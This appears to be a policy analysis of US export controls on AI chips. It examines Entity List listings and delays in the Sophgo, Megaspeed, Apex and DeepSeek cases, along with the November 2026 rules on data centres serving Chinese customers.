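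BIS's voting rules make it needlessly awkward to add an alias to an existing entry. Changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single agency could block the alias. The other agencies could get around the objection by listing the name separately, which takes only a majority.

A list of aliases also goes out of date unless officials keep looking for new ones. Koren and Spicher calculate that BIS added to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made no additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. They argue that if the list stops growing, it will cover fewer of the relevant companies over time, because procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries.

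### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and cannot freely buy advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart, found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions* reports that the chip matched one Sophgo had ordered from TSMC, and that TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo is an affiliate of Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining equipment, according to Silicon UK's *US ‘Adding Sophgo’ To Blacklist Over Link To Huawei AI Chip*.

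Sophgo denied having had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching the design Sophgo ordered, and that they had probably gone to Huawei. His production figure is an estimate because TechInsights could examine only a small number of processors. The teardown is strong evidence that TSMC made the chip and that Huawei obtained it, but much weaker evidence of how Huawei obtained it, because Sophgo might have ordered it for Huawei from the start or sold it to someone who passed it on.

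The Bureau of Industry and Security listed Sophgo and 15 related companies, two of them in Singapore, on 16 January 2025. It said the companies had supported the development of advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, supplied Chinese public security bodies, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". The bureau did not mention TSMC or the Ascend processor, but Freifeld (2025), in *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, reported that Sophgo's chip "was illegally incorporated" into Huawei's product.

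Under the risk test, Sophgo's listing could be correct even if its denial is true, so proof that the company never dealt with Huawei might not be enough to get it removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used the same ground in December 2022, when it listed the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory because of a risk of diversion to Huawei and to the camera maker Hikvision (*Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal*, 2022).

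The Sophgo notice also uses inconsistent names. Its explanation refers to "Chengdu Suanfeng Technology", but the list entry is for "Chengdu Suanze Technology". If both companies exist, the restrictions cover Suanze, but suppliers might reasonably avoid both.

The listing could not recover chips that TSMC had already delivered. A year after the first discovery, TechInsights took apart several samples of a later processor, the Ascend 910C. It concluded that TSMC had made the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The dies may well date from before TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

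### How long the gaps lasted

The delays are hard to compare because each is measured from a different starting point. The table also includes two older groups of front companies unrelated to AI chips.

| Case | Starting point | BIS's response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettrix | Former Sugon managers founded it in December 2019 | Listed it in March 2025 | Five years and three months |
| Tenco | BIS listed it in May 2019; the dates of its new names are unknown | Added aliases in December 2022 and July 2024 | 43 months to the first new alias, 19 more to the next three |
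| Sophgo | TechInsights' discovery in October 2024 | Listed it in January 2025 | About three months |
| Fronts for Intertech Instruments, Russia | BIS listed Intertech in March 2021 | Listed two fronts in June 2022 | 16 months |
| Fronts for the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, Pakistan | BIS listed the organisation in September 2014 | Listed further fronts in October 2024 | Ten years |

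BIS acted fastest on Sophgo, but only if the time is counted from when TechInsights found the chip. The chip orders came earlier, and nobody outside the companies involved could have spotted the problem from a list of names. Nettrix's origins were public, so faster investigation would have helped less there than with Sophgo, and faster decisions would have helped more.

The ten-year interval probably overstates the delay, because some of the Pakistani organisation's fronts may have been new. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024) states that the organisation had used intermediaries since 2010, four years before the bureau first listed it.

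Intermediaries can also be too small and numerous to list. C4ADS, a Washington research group that worked on the 2024 investigation, reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2024) reported that some organisations in those documents were already on the Entity List, so BIS had named the right buyers but they could still find sellers. C4ADS (2026) later found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts. If BIS listed one of these sellers, another could easily take over such small orders.

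### Listing an address

In June 2024, BIS tried to deal with short-lived companies by adding eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List. It associated the addresses with shell companies that were sending goods to Russia. Such a listing covers every company at the address, so owners can't escape it by registering a new company in the same office.

This harms the other tenants. In Hong Kong, company-service firms often register many unrelated businesses at one office. An innocent business can move, but its suppliers will still have the old address in their records. A shell company can move too, probably more cheaply, because it has no staff or equipment to move.

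Mainland China has similar addresses. One of the six addresses in Tenco's entry is Room 201, Block A, at "No.1 Qianhaiwan 1 Road" in Shenzhen, which appears to be a registration address shared by thousands of companies in the city's Qianhai zone. BIS listed it under Tenco's name, not as a separate entry. But a supplier that treats every shared address as a red flag would have to investigate all those companies.

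BIS has also attached an address to the wrong company. When it listed Oriental Logistics Group LTD in September 2020, one of the Hong Kong addresses it gave belonged to Oriental Logistics Group Ltd., a different, unlisted firm. The two names, as BIS printed them, differ only in capitalization and a full stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision and Correction of Entries, and Removal of Entities* (2022) removed the address after 21 months, in response to information from a removal request. This is one of the clearest false positives in BIS's published notices, because the agency said that the address was not the listed company's.

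A shared building can be only weak evidence that two companies are connected. BIS listed the Dubai company German Sky International Trading in 2019 for preventing checks on its goods, and Mega Fast Cargo in 2024 for evasive conduct during checks. Both entries give an address in Riqqa Al Buteen Plaza, though they spell the name differently. BIS did not claim that the companies were connected, and an office building may have dozens of tenants.

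### On-site checks

An end-use check can catch an intermediary that is not on any list. US officials visit the buyer and ask to see the goods or documents showing where they went. If they cannot confirm that the buyer is genuine, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may put it on the Unverified List. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List (UVL)* (2019) explains that the agency may use this list when it lacks enough information to put a company on the Entity List.

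An end-use check can fail for reasons that have little to do with the buyer. Inspectors may not find the company at the address on the export papers, or the host government may refuse to arrange a visit. If a government's lack of cooperation prevents a check for 60 days after BIS puts a company on the Unverified List, BIS may move the company to the Entity List. LexBlog reports that BIS applied this policy to nine Russian parties in December 2022. The policy puts pressure on governments, but some of the nine parties may have done nothing wrong.

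It also seems to produce results when governments respond. On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed 25 Chinese companies from its restricted lists after checks confirmed that they were genuine. They had come under suspicion largely because nobody had visited them. Few other procedures in US export controls clear so many companies at once using evidence about the companies themselves.

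Checks work best on goods that stay in one place. An inspector could ask Sophgo to produce the chips it had ordered, and would learn a lot if it could not. A visit to Nettrix would have shown that it had a real factory making servers, but not whether it was working for Sugon. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, suggested to Asia Times that the government license a very small amount of trade at first and check how the buyer used the goods before allowing more. This would limit the damage from a dishonest buyer, but only for sales that need a licence.

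### Duties on chipmakers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the TSMC discovery with a listing and a new rule. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced both on 15 January. The rule applies to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and to the companies that package the finished silicon.

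A foundry now needs a licence to export certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised designer attests that their performance is below the controlled level, or the company that packages them verifies how many transistors they contain. That company must be either the foundry itself, packaging outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, or an approved packaging company. Foundries also have to report more about newer customers that may pose a heightened risk of diversion.

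A company that orders chips for someone else can easily lie about the user, but it would find it much harder to lie about the number of transistors, because the foundry or packager can check. The rule would therefore have made Sophgo's orders harder to place even if no one had suspected a link to Huawei.

The rule reduces the risk of missing firms that should be restricted, but increases the risk of restricting harmless ones. Under the Entity List, a foundry can supply an unknown company unless some other control applies. Under this rule, an unknown designer is restricted by default, so a new firm designing harmless chips has to get approval, find a packager that meets the conditions or wait for its foundry to obtain a licence. It can seek approval through the process BIS created for adding designers to the approved list. A large designer will manage this more easily than a start-up, and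 a foundry with plenty of customers may not take on the start-up at all.

### Former colleagues and shared premises

The listing rules cover companies that act on behalf of a listed party, so BIS can treat a front as part of the company behind it. A successor is harder to deal with because it may be acting for itself, even if its managers have the same skills, customers and habits as they did at the old company.

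If BIS wants to keep American technology away from a group of engineers who build military supercomputers, it matters little which company employs them. A listing fails if they can escape it by registering a new firm, whatever their motives. This is a good argument for acting early against Nettrix, since 200 people left together, under a vice president, within six months of Sugon's listing.

But restricting a company because of where its staff used to work would punish people for leaving a listed company, which a listing might be expected to encourage. An engineer who leaves a military supplier for a maker of civilian servers reduces the supplier's capacity. If the restrictions follow the engineer, engineers have less reason to leave, and other employers have a reason not to hire anyone from a listed company. Sugon laid off hundreds of workers, who had to find new jobs, most likely in the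 same industry.

The new company's activities are better evidence for listing it than its founders' backgrounds. Nettrix's manufacturing for Sugon would have been a reason to list it even if its managers had come from a rival. The overlap in customers is also some evidence, particularly where those customers do defence research, though two large server makers in one country will always share some buyers. The Kunshan complex is harder to judge from public information. Sharing a production line would suggest that the firms are one business, but renting offices in the same technology park would not.

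When many employees leave a newly listed company for a new one, BIS could investigate the new company at once without automatically restricting it. It could ask for the names of the company's owners and main customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a red flag for suppliers. Nettrix would have faced those questions in 2020. An honest successor could answer them in a few weeks. If a successor lied in its written answers and the lie came out, BIS would have a specific fact on which to list it.

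## Megaspeed and DeepSeek: late listings and withheld listings

BIS can be slow to list a company that officials already suspect. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, in 2024, but BIS did not list it until 23 November 2026. The End-User Review Committee reportedly approved listing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in 2025, but BIS had not published the entry as of June 2026.

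### Two years of investigation

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, where the agents interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not say what the agents had found.

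Some details had come out a year earlier. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, after The New York Times investigated Megaspeed. According to his letter, Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year. Its offices in Malaysia and Singapore were almost empty, and US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Chips may be left in boxes because someone plans to ship them on or because the data centre is unfinished, so finding them justifies suspicion but proves little. Cotton asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed, apparently unaware that Commerce was already doing so.

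Seventeen months passed between the on-site check and the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

This is odd, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the committee adds companies by majority vote. The Trade Representative has no vote, but State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of the five votes if the Treasury took part. Either the committee never voted, or it voted and BIS did not publish the result. Commerce could have caused the delay in either case. It chairs the committee, and the 30-day limit for voting starts only when the chair circulates a proposal. BIS, which publishes the rule, is also part of Commerce.

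Officials and their critics explain the delay differently. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) summarises a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, cited reports that Commerce had suspended the inquiry after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel.

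Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, did contact BIS investigators in August 2025. *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told two House committees he had wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. Teter did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing. The order of events is weak evidence that Nvidia influenced the inquiry, because the Justice Department was taking over the case at about the same time.

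The Justice Department's request would explain why Commerce stopped its own inquiry, but it is a poor explanation for why Megaspeed was not listed. The committee needs only reasonable cause to list a company and can do so without waiting for a prosecution. Megaspeed had known of the investigation since agents interviewed its chief executive, so prosecutors had no need to delay a listing to avoid alerting it.

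BIS finally acted during a public scandal, and Cotton has asked why Commerce waited until then. Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

### A finding of risk

BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies because it saw a "significant risk" that they were diverting advanced computing goods or would start to, according to the rule text quoted by Bot Mutiny. BIS did not say that any chips had reached an unauthorised user. No criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported by 24 November.

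The rule also includes a more general statement that the US government has determined that the companies are "acting contrary to" American security or foreign policy interests. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) quotes this statement. BIS uses much the same wording in other listing rules, whatever the specific reason for the listing. A reader who sees only the general statement could easily conclude that officials have established misconduct, when the specific explanation concerns a risk.

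The seven companies include Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and its businesses in Malaysia and Thailand. BIS had to name each of them because it has suspended the Affiliates Rule. According to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026), the entries cover all items subject to US export rules, with a presumption of denial for licence applications, and took effect on 23 November, two days before the rule listing the companies appeared in the Federal Register.

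One of the entries may give the wrong country. BIS listed three companies under Malaysia, but the Malaysian side recognised only two, according to the headline of 報新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). The third is probably PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company and the other two names end in the Malaysian equivalent, "Sdn Bhd". A listing applies wherever a company does business, so the mistake would not exempt the company, but it could mislead a supplier that uses the country to match customers to entries.

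Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that Alice Huang left in August 2025, that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, and that verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business. Singapore is conducting its own investigation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the country does not enforce American export controls but helps with American checks and investigates possible breaches of its own laws.

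### Apex and the advance payment

The seventh company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and said it would "seek all legal avenues" to protect its rights and reputation.

Apex's connection with Megaspeed is financial. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises corporate records and customs data obtained by Bloomberg. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it as much as nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Alibaba rent computing power and that the payment was a deposit, which data-centre companies like Megaspeed commonly require before they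 buy chips.

That explanation is plausible, and the arrangement would generally have been lawful, because US rules did not then control the use of chips over the internet. The timing suggests that Alibaba's money helped Megaspeed buy the chips, but not that anyone moved them to China.

The security for the payment is a better reason to see a risk. According to records Liang obtained, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex. If that equipment included servers with restricted chips and Megaspeed failed to meet its obligations, Apex, whose ultimate parent is Chinese, might have had a claim to the servers. Taking them would probably have required a US licence. BIS has not said whether it relied on the pledge, and it is unclear what specific findings led it to list Apex.

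Alibaba denied an accusation that BIS had not made. Apex could meet the test for listing even if it proved that it had never diverted a chip, because BIS claimed only that Apex might be or become involved in diversion. Sophgo was in the same position after BIS cited a risk of diversion to Huawei.

Alibaba's legal options are also narrower than its statement suggests. Apex can ask the committee to remove it or sue as Esquel did, but it cannot make a judge examine the evidence, which Alibaba can do in its suit over the Pentagon's list.

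The listing has little effect on Apex's access to the most advanced chips, because suppliers already needed a licence to sell them to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent. It does restrict Apex's access to ordinary servers and other American goods. The listing may affect Megaspeed more, since its owner is in Singapore, although BIS added Singapore that same month to the countries for which such chips need a licence.

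### How a company can answer a risk

A company accused of diverting chips can respond by showing that it still has them. Each server has a serial number, so an inspector can check the machines in a data centre against the supplier's invoices. If they all match, the accusation fails, at least for those machines.

The same inspection would only partly rebut a finding of risk. It would show that the chips had stayed in place so far, but officials could still worry about the company's owners, its customers or what it might do next year. No single document can rule out these risks. The company's best answer is to make diversion harder, for example by accepting regular inspections, giving auditors access to its customer contracts and removing any lender's claim on the servers. But it would have to guess which of these steps matters, because BIS has not said where it thinks the risk comes from.

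BIS could give more useful reasons without exposing its sources. It could say whether it is concerned about missing chips, false information from the company, Chinese ownership or a customer's rights over the equipment. Megaspeed already knows that agents visited its premises and whom they interviewed, so secrecy is a weak reason for not telling it the general nature of the problem.

If the criminal investigation ends without charges, that would not settle whether Megaspeed belongs on the list either. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a significant risk exists. The evidence against a company can meet BIS's standard but not the prosecutors' for years. BIS should at least review Megaspeed's entry when the investigation ends, since investigators will by then know much more about where the chips went.

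### The cost of waiting for proof

The case for acting on a risk can be put as a comparison of two errors. Let p be the probability that a company will divert chips, H the harm if BIS fails to list a company that does, and C the harm of listing one that does not. Listing causes less expected harm than waiting if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

If a missed diverter does nine times as much harm as a mistaken listing, BIS should list any company with more than a 10 percent chance of diverting. Of ten companies just above that level, about nine would be innocent. A sensible list could therefore consist mostly of companies that would never have diverted anything. BIS has not put a number on "significant", so nobody outside the government can tell how many innocent companies it is willing to list.

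Waiting usually gives BIS more evidence, but the suspect may meanwhile be buying chips that BIS cannot get back, which reduces the harm a listing can prevent. The choice of date mattered a great deal in Megaspeed's case.

| Date of listing | Evidence available | Sales the listing could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, when the inquiry opened | Suspicious activity found through monitoring | Possibly a large share of Megaspeed's purchases |
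| June 2025, after the on-site check | Also the visit, the interview and any records Nvidia had supplied | Mainly sales by other suppliers, since Nvidia had stopped selling |
| November 2026, the actual date | Also anything the criminal investigation had found | Later sales, including parts and ordinary servers |
| After a conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Sales after a trial that may never take place |

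The chips began arriving in June 2024. If the imports themselves raised suspicion, officials probably opened the inquiry in the second half of that year, when a listing could still have stopped many of the purchases. At nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, a year's chips would have been worth roughly $2 billion. That figure overstates the harm from waiting if some or all of the chips stayed in lawful use, as they may have.

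Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that BIS should have listed Megaspeed when the investigation began. If BIS did this routinely, it would penalize companies just for being investigated, however attractive an early listing of Megaspeed looks in hindsight. Monitoring software and tips flag companies for many reasons, and officials open inquiries partly to find out which flagged companies are harmless.

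June 2025 was probably the best time to list Megaspeed. Agents had by then visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, so officials had more than an initial suspicion and a listing would not have revealed the inquiry. BIS could also have privately told Nvidia and the main server makers in 2024 that their sales to Megaspeed needed a licence. Such a notice harms an innocent company's reputation less than a listing does, and BIS can withdraw it quietly.

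The effect of the remaining delay is disputed. Cotton wrote that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia in summer 2025, when Malaysia and Singapore began to act against smuggling. Cantwell alleged that suspending the inquiry let Megaspeed keep acquiring advanced chips. Both could be right if Megaspeed bought from other suppliers. Nvidia's "no sell" decision was only its own policy, while a listing would have made it illegal for any supplier to send Megaspeed goods subject to American export controls without a licence.

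### DeepSeek and the unpublished names

In 2025 the committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List as threats to national security. The administration held off to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 17 June based on unnamed sources. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations.

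If the report is right and the committee's evidence was sound, these companies are unusual false negatives. BIS had failed to identify Biren's new subsidiaries, and it may not have known of Tenco's new names when the company adopted them. But officials had investigated DeepSeek, decided that it met the test and then left it unrestricted.

Withholding the listings has less practical effect than the number of names suggests, because the controls on the most advanced chips cover Chinese companies whether or not they are listed. Without a listing, DeepSeek and CXMT can more easily obtain other goods, including less sensitive chipmaking equipment. This probably matters more to CXMT, which runs factories and needs a steady supply of parts, than to DeepSeek, which writes software.

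A withheld listing also creates a due process problem. DeepSeek faces a public accusation but has no entry that it can ask the committee to remove. Suppliers who read the report may refuse its orders, and BIS has not published even the few sentences of explanation that accompany a listing. The other companies may not know that the committee has voted on them.

The evidence also gets older. If BIS published the names in 2027, some of the evidence would probably be more than two years old, and companies might have changed owners or stopped the work that concerned the committee. As in the Kadi case, facts that once justified a listing may no longer be enough. The committee should therefore check the evidence again before BIS publishes an old decision, although a full new inquiry for each of more than 100 companies would take a lot of staff time.

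### The pause after October 2025

DeepSeek's case was part of a wider pause. Koren and Spicher found no additions from October 2025 to at least 26 June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. At the earlier average of one round every 35 days, BIS would have published about seven rounds in that time. They attribute the pause to the truce that followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, when Commerce stopped taking export control actions affecting China and suspended the Affiliates Rule.

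The timing and the Reuters report support this explanation. A shortage of staff or of suspicious companies probably would not have stopped additions so suddenly, and the committee had reportedly approved more than enough names to continue. The pause applied to the whole list, which suggests it delayed action against intermediaries in third countries as well as Chinese companies.

The existing entries still had some effect. Six of the seven American export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June arose from Entity List violations. But those cases concern companies that BIS had already listed, and investigators cannot bring such a case where no entry exists.

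BIS was adding companies again by 23 November, when it listed Megaspeed and Apex. Only a week earlier, Cantwell had noted in her letter that Lutnick was about to travel to China with the president for a summit. None of the seven entries is for a company in mainland China, but BIS did list a subsidiary of Alibaba, possibly for the first time, which shows that the truce did not protect every Chinese-owned business. The public scandal over Megaspeed may have made this case an exception.

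### A police institute and a drugs agreement

Governments can also trade removals for concessions. In 2020 BIS listed the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, over alleged human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. China complained that the listing obstructed cooperation against illegal drugs. BIS removed the institute in November 2023, the day after Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and China agreed to act against trade in the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

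A State Department spokesman defended the removal by citing the steps China was willing to take against those chemicals. That may have been a good bargain, since fentanyl and similar drugs were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. But those steps had no bearing on what the institute had done in Xinjiang or was likely to do next. Unlike Sandvine, which got off the list by changing its own conduct, the institute got off because its government promised to act against the chemicals.

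Removing a company from the list requires a unanimous vote, but that is much less of an obstacle when the president wants a deal, because the heads of all the voting agencies work for him.

### How much diplomacy should count

The legal test for listing covers American "foreign policy interests" as well as national security, so a president may reasonably judge that listing 100 companies now would damage those interests. The Affiliates Rule had provoked retaliation from China, according to Koren and Spicher. China also processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. If it cut off supplies in response to new listings, the damage to American industry could exceed the benefit of stopping some sales of ordinary servers.

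This argument is strongest for companies like DeepSeek, since withholding their names leaves the controls on the most advanced chips in place. It is much weaker for a company outside China that can buy those chips without a licence until BIS lists it, as Megaspeed apparently could for most of the investigation. Postponing such a company's listing, for whatever reason, risks losing control of the chips.

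Diplomatic discretion also makes the list a less reliable guide to which companies are dangerous. A supplier that finds no entry for a Chinese customer cannot tell whether officials have never examined the company, have cleared it, or have approved a listing but withheld it. The resulting errors favour companies whose governments can threaten retaliation, so a small trading firm in Singapore or Dubai may face restrictions while a more dangerous company in China does not.

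Trading list entries also weakens a listed company's reason to reform. If its government can negotiate a removal, the company may do better by lobbying its own ministry than by changing its customers. Governments may also list more companies so they have something to give up later. China appears to have bargained with its own list already, since its two-month extension of the suspension for 16 American entities matches the American extension for the Affiliates Rule.

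Timing listings around trade negotiations also undermines the case for judicial deference. Courts give officials wide latitude over listings partly because officials are better placed to judge security threats. That reasoning applies less well to decisions about when a listing would disrupt trade talks. A company that BIS lists after talks break down could fairly ask whether the government had found new evidence or just had less reason to hold back.

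A president will sometimes need to postpone a listing, so an outright ban on postponement would be unrealistic. Congress could instead require BIS to publish each approved entry within, say, 60 days unless the president postpones it in writing for a fixed period and tells the relevant committees of Congress in confidence. When that period ended, the committee that approved the entry would recheck the evidence. The rule could also require BIS to disclose publicly that it removed a party for diplomatic reasons, so that suppliers do not mistake the removal for a finding that the party is safe.

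## The November 2026 chip rule: controls by headquarters, country and use

BIS could leave DeepSeek off the Entity List without giving it unrestricted access to the most advanced chips, because a separate licence requirement covers every company headquartered in China. In 2026 the US government began relying more on such broad categories, based on a company's headquarters, its location or what it does with the chips. But officials first had to settle a dispute over whether the existing licence requirement was fully in force.

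### The May guidance

The headquarters requirement dates from 17 November 2023 and also applies to a Chinese company's subsidiaries in other countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for the most powerful chips worldwide. The rule also moved the headquarters requirement for those chips into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide requirement. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but it did not say whether the headquarters requirement still applied to those chips.

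An anonymous paper, "The floodgates have quietly opened", circulated in Washington at the end of May 2026. It argued that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had for a year been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS replied on Sunday 31 May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said the licence requirement still applied, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule and the decision not to enforce that rule had not affected it.

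Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that some officials believed such sales had been legal until that Sunday, while a BIS official said the loophole had never existed. Lawyers also described the guidance differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) treats the requirement as fully in force since 2023, while Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity.

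BIS probably has the better legal argument. In a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), it said it was keeping a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, which suggests it thought they needed a licence. That evidence is not conclusive, because the policy would also have applied in the 45 countries, including most of the Middle East, where nobody disputed the licence requirement. But BIS had said nothing about the rest of the world for a year, and a company that assembles servers could honestly have misread the rules.

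It is unclear how many chips, if any, Chinese companies bought in that time. A single industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands, according to a Reuters report carried by The Star, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). An Nvidia official said that a letter from the Commerce Department had already barred the company's own sales. Nvidia also said that its partners had acted as though there were no loophole, and some firms had in fact applied for licences to ship its chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. BIS had not admitted to failing to enforce the controls, despite the title of a commentary by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). The commentary's main evidence was a surge in orders to Southeast Asia, which the region's boom in data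 centres could also explain.

BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using their chips until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined the term. An operator that had bought chips in good faith for a Chinese-owned business therefore could not be sure that it qualified.

### Computing for Chinese customers

The headquarters requirement covered the supply of chips but not their use over the internet. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Earlier BIS guidance warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A supplier would rarely know that, because customers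 don't need to tell a cloud provider what their models are for.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 depends on facts that a supplier has a better chance of finding out. It applies to shipments to any data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule covers these data centres "wherever located", although an early news report, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), described the control as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications case by case.

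Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip, TPP is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used.

Nvidia's H200 chip performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 of these chips would reach the threshold. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech reportedly rents in Jakarta each have more than twice the H200's TPP, so together they total roughly seven times the threshold.

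An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. It is less clear whether an operator has to add together the computing it provides to several small Chinese customers. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing for "an entity" in one part and for "companies" in another.

An operator also needs a licence if its data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

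Recommendation systems are exempt, but an operator may find it hard to apply the exemption. A company like ByteDance runs recommendation systems and trains AI models, and it can do both on the same chips. The operator would have to ask the customer how it divides its computing between the two uses, and might have no way to check the answer.

### Five countries and an American exception

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the customer is. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a Malaysian university for its own research, even if the university has no connection with China. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

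Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly, and BIS warns that its reporting instructions may change. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same model. The difference is easier to justify as a way to focus checks on buyers that US officials cannot readily investigate than as a judgement about any particular buyer. The American company still needs a licence if it provides significant computing power to Chinese customers.

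The country requirement can also stop sales that the Entity List could not. BIS cannot add Aivres to the Entity List because Aivres is a US person, but the company now needs a licence to send advanced servers to a Malaysian-owned data centre.

The US government has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from them, require licences for more of their chip purchases or downgrade their status under US export rules. It could also put companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List, so the new controls still depend partly on naming companies.

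### Checks on customers and designers

Data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must now carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes checking whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. BIS had previously published warning signs and suggested checks for chip exporters. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, the checks included finding out when a customer was incorporated and who owned it, and getting a data centre to confirm in writing that it had the equipment to run the chips.

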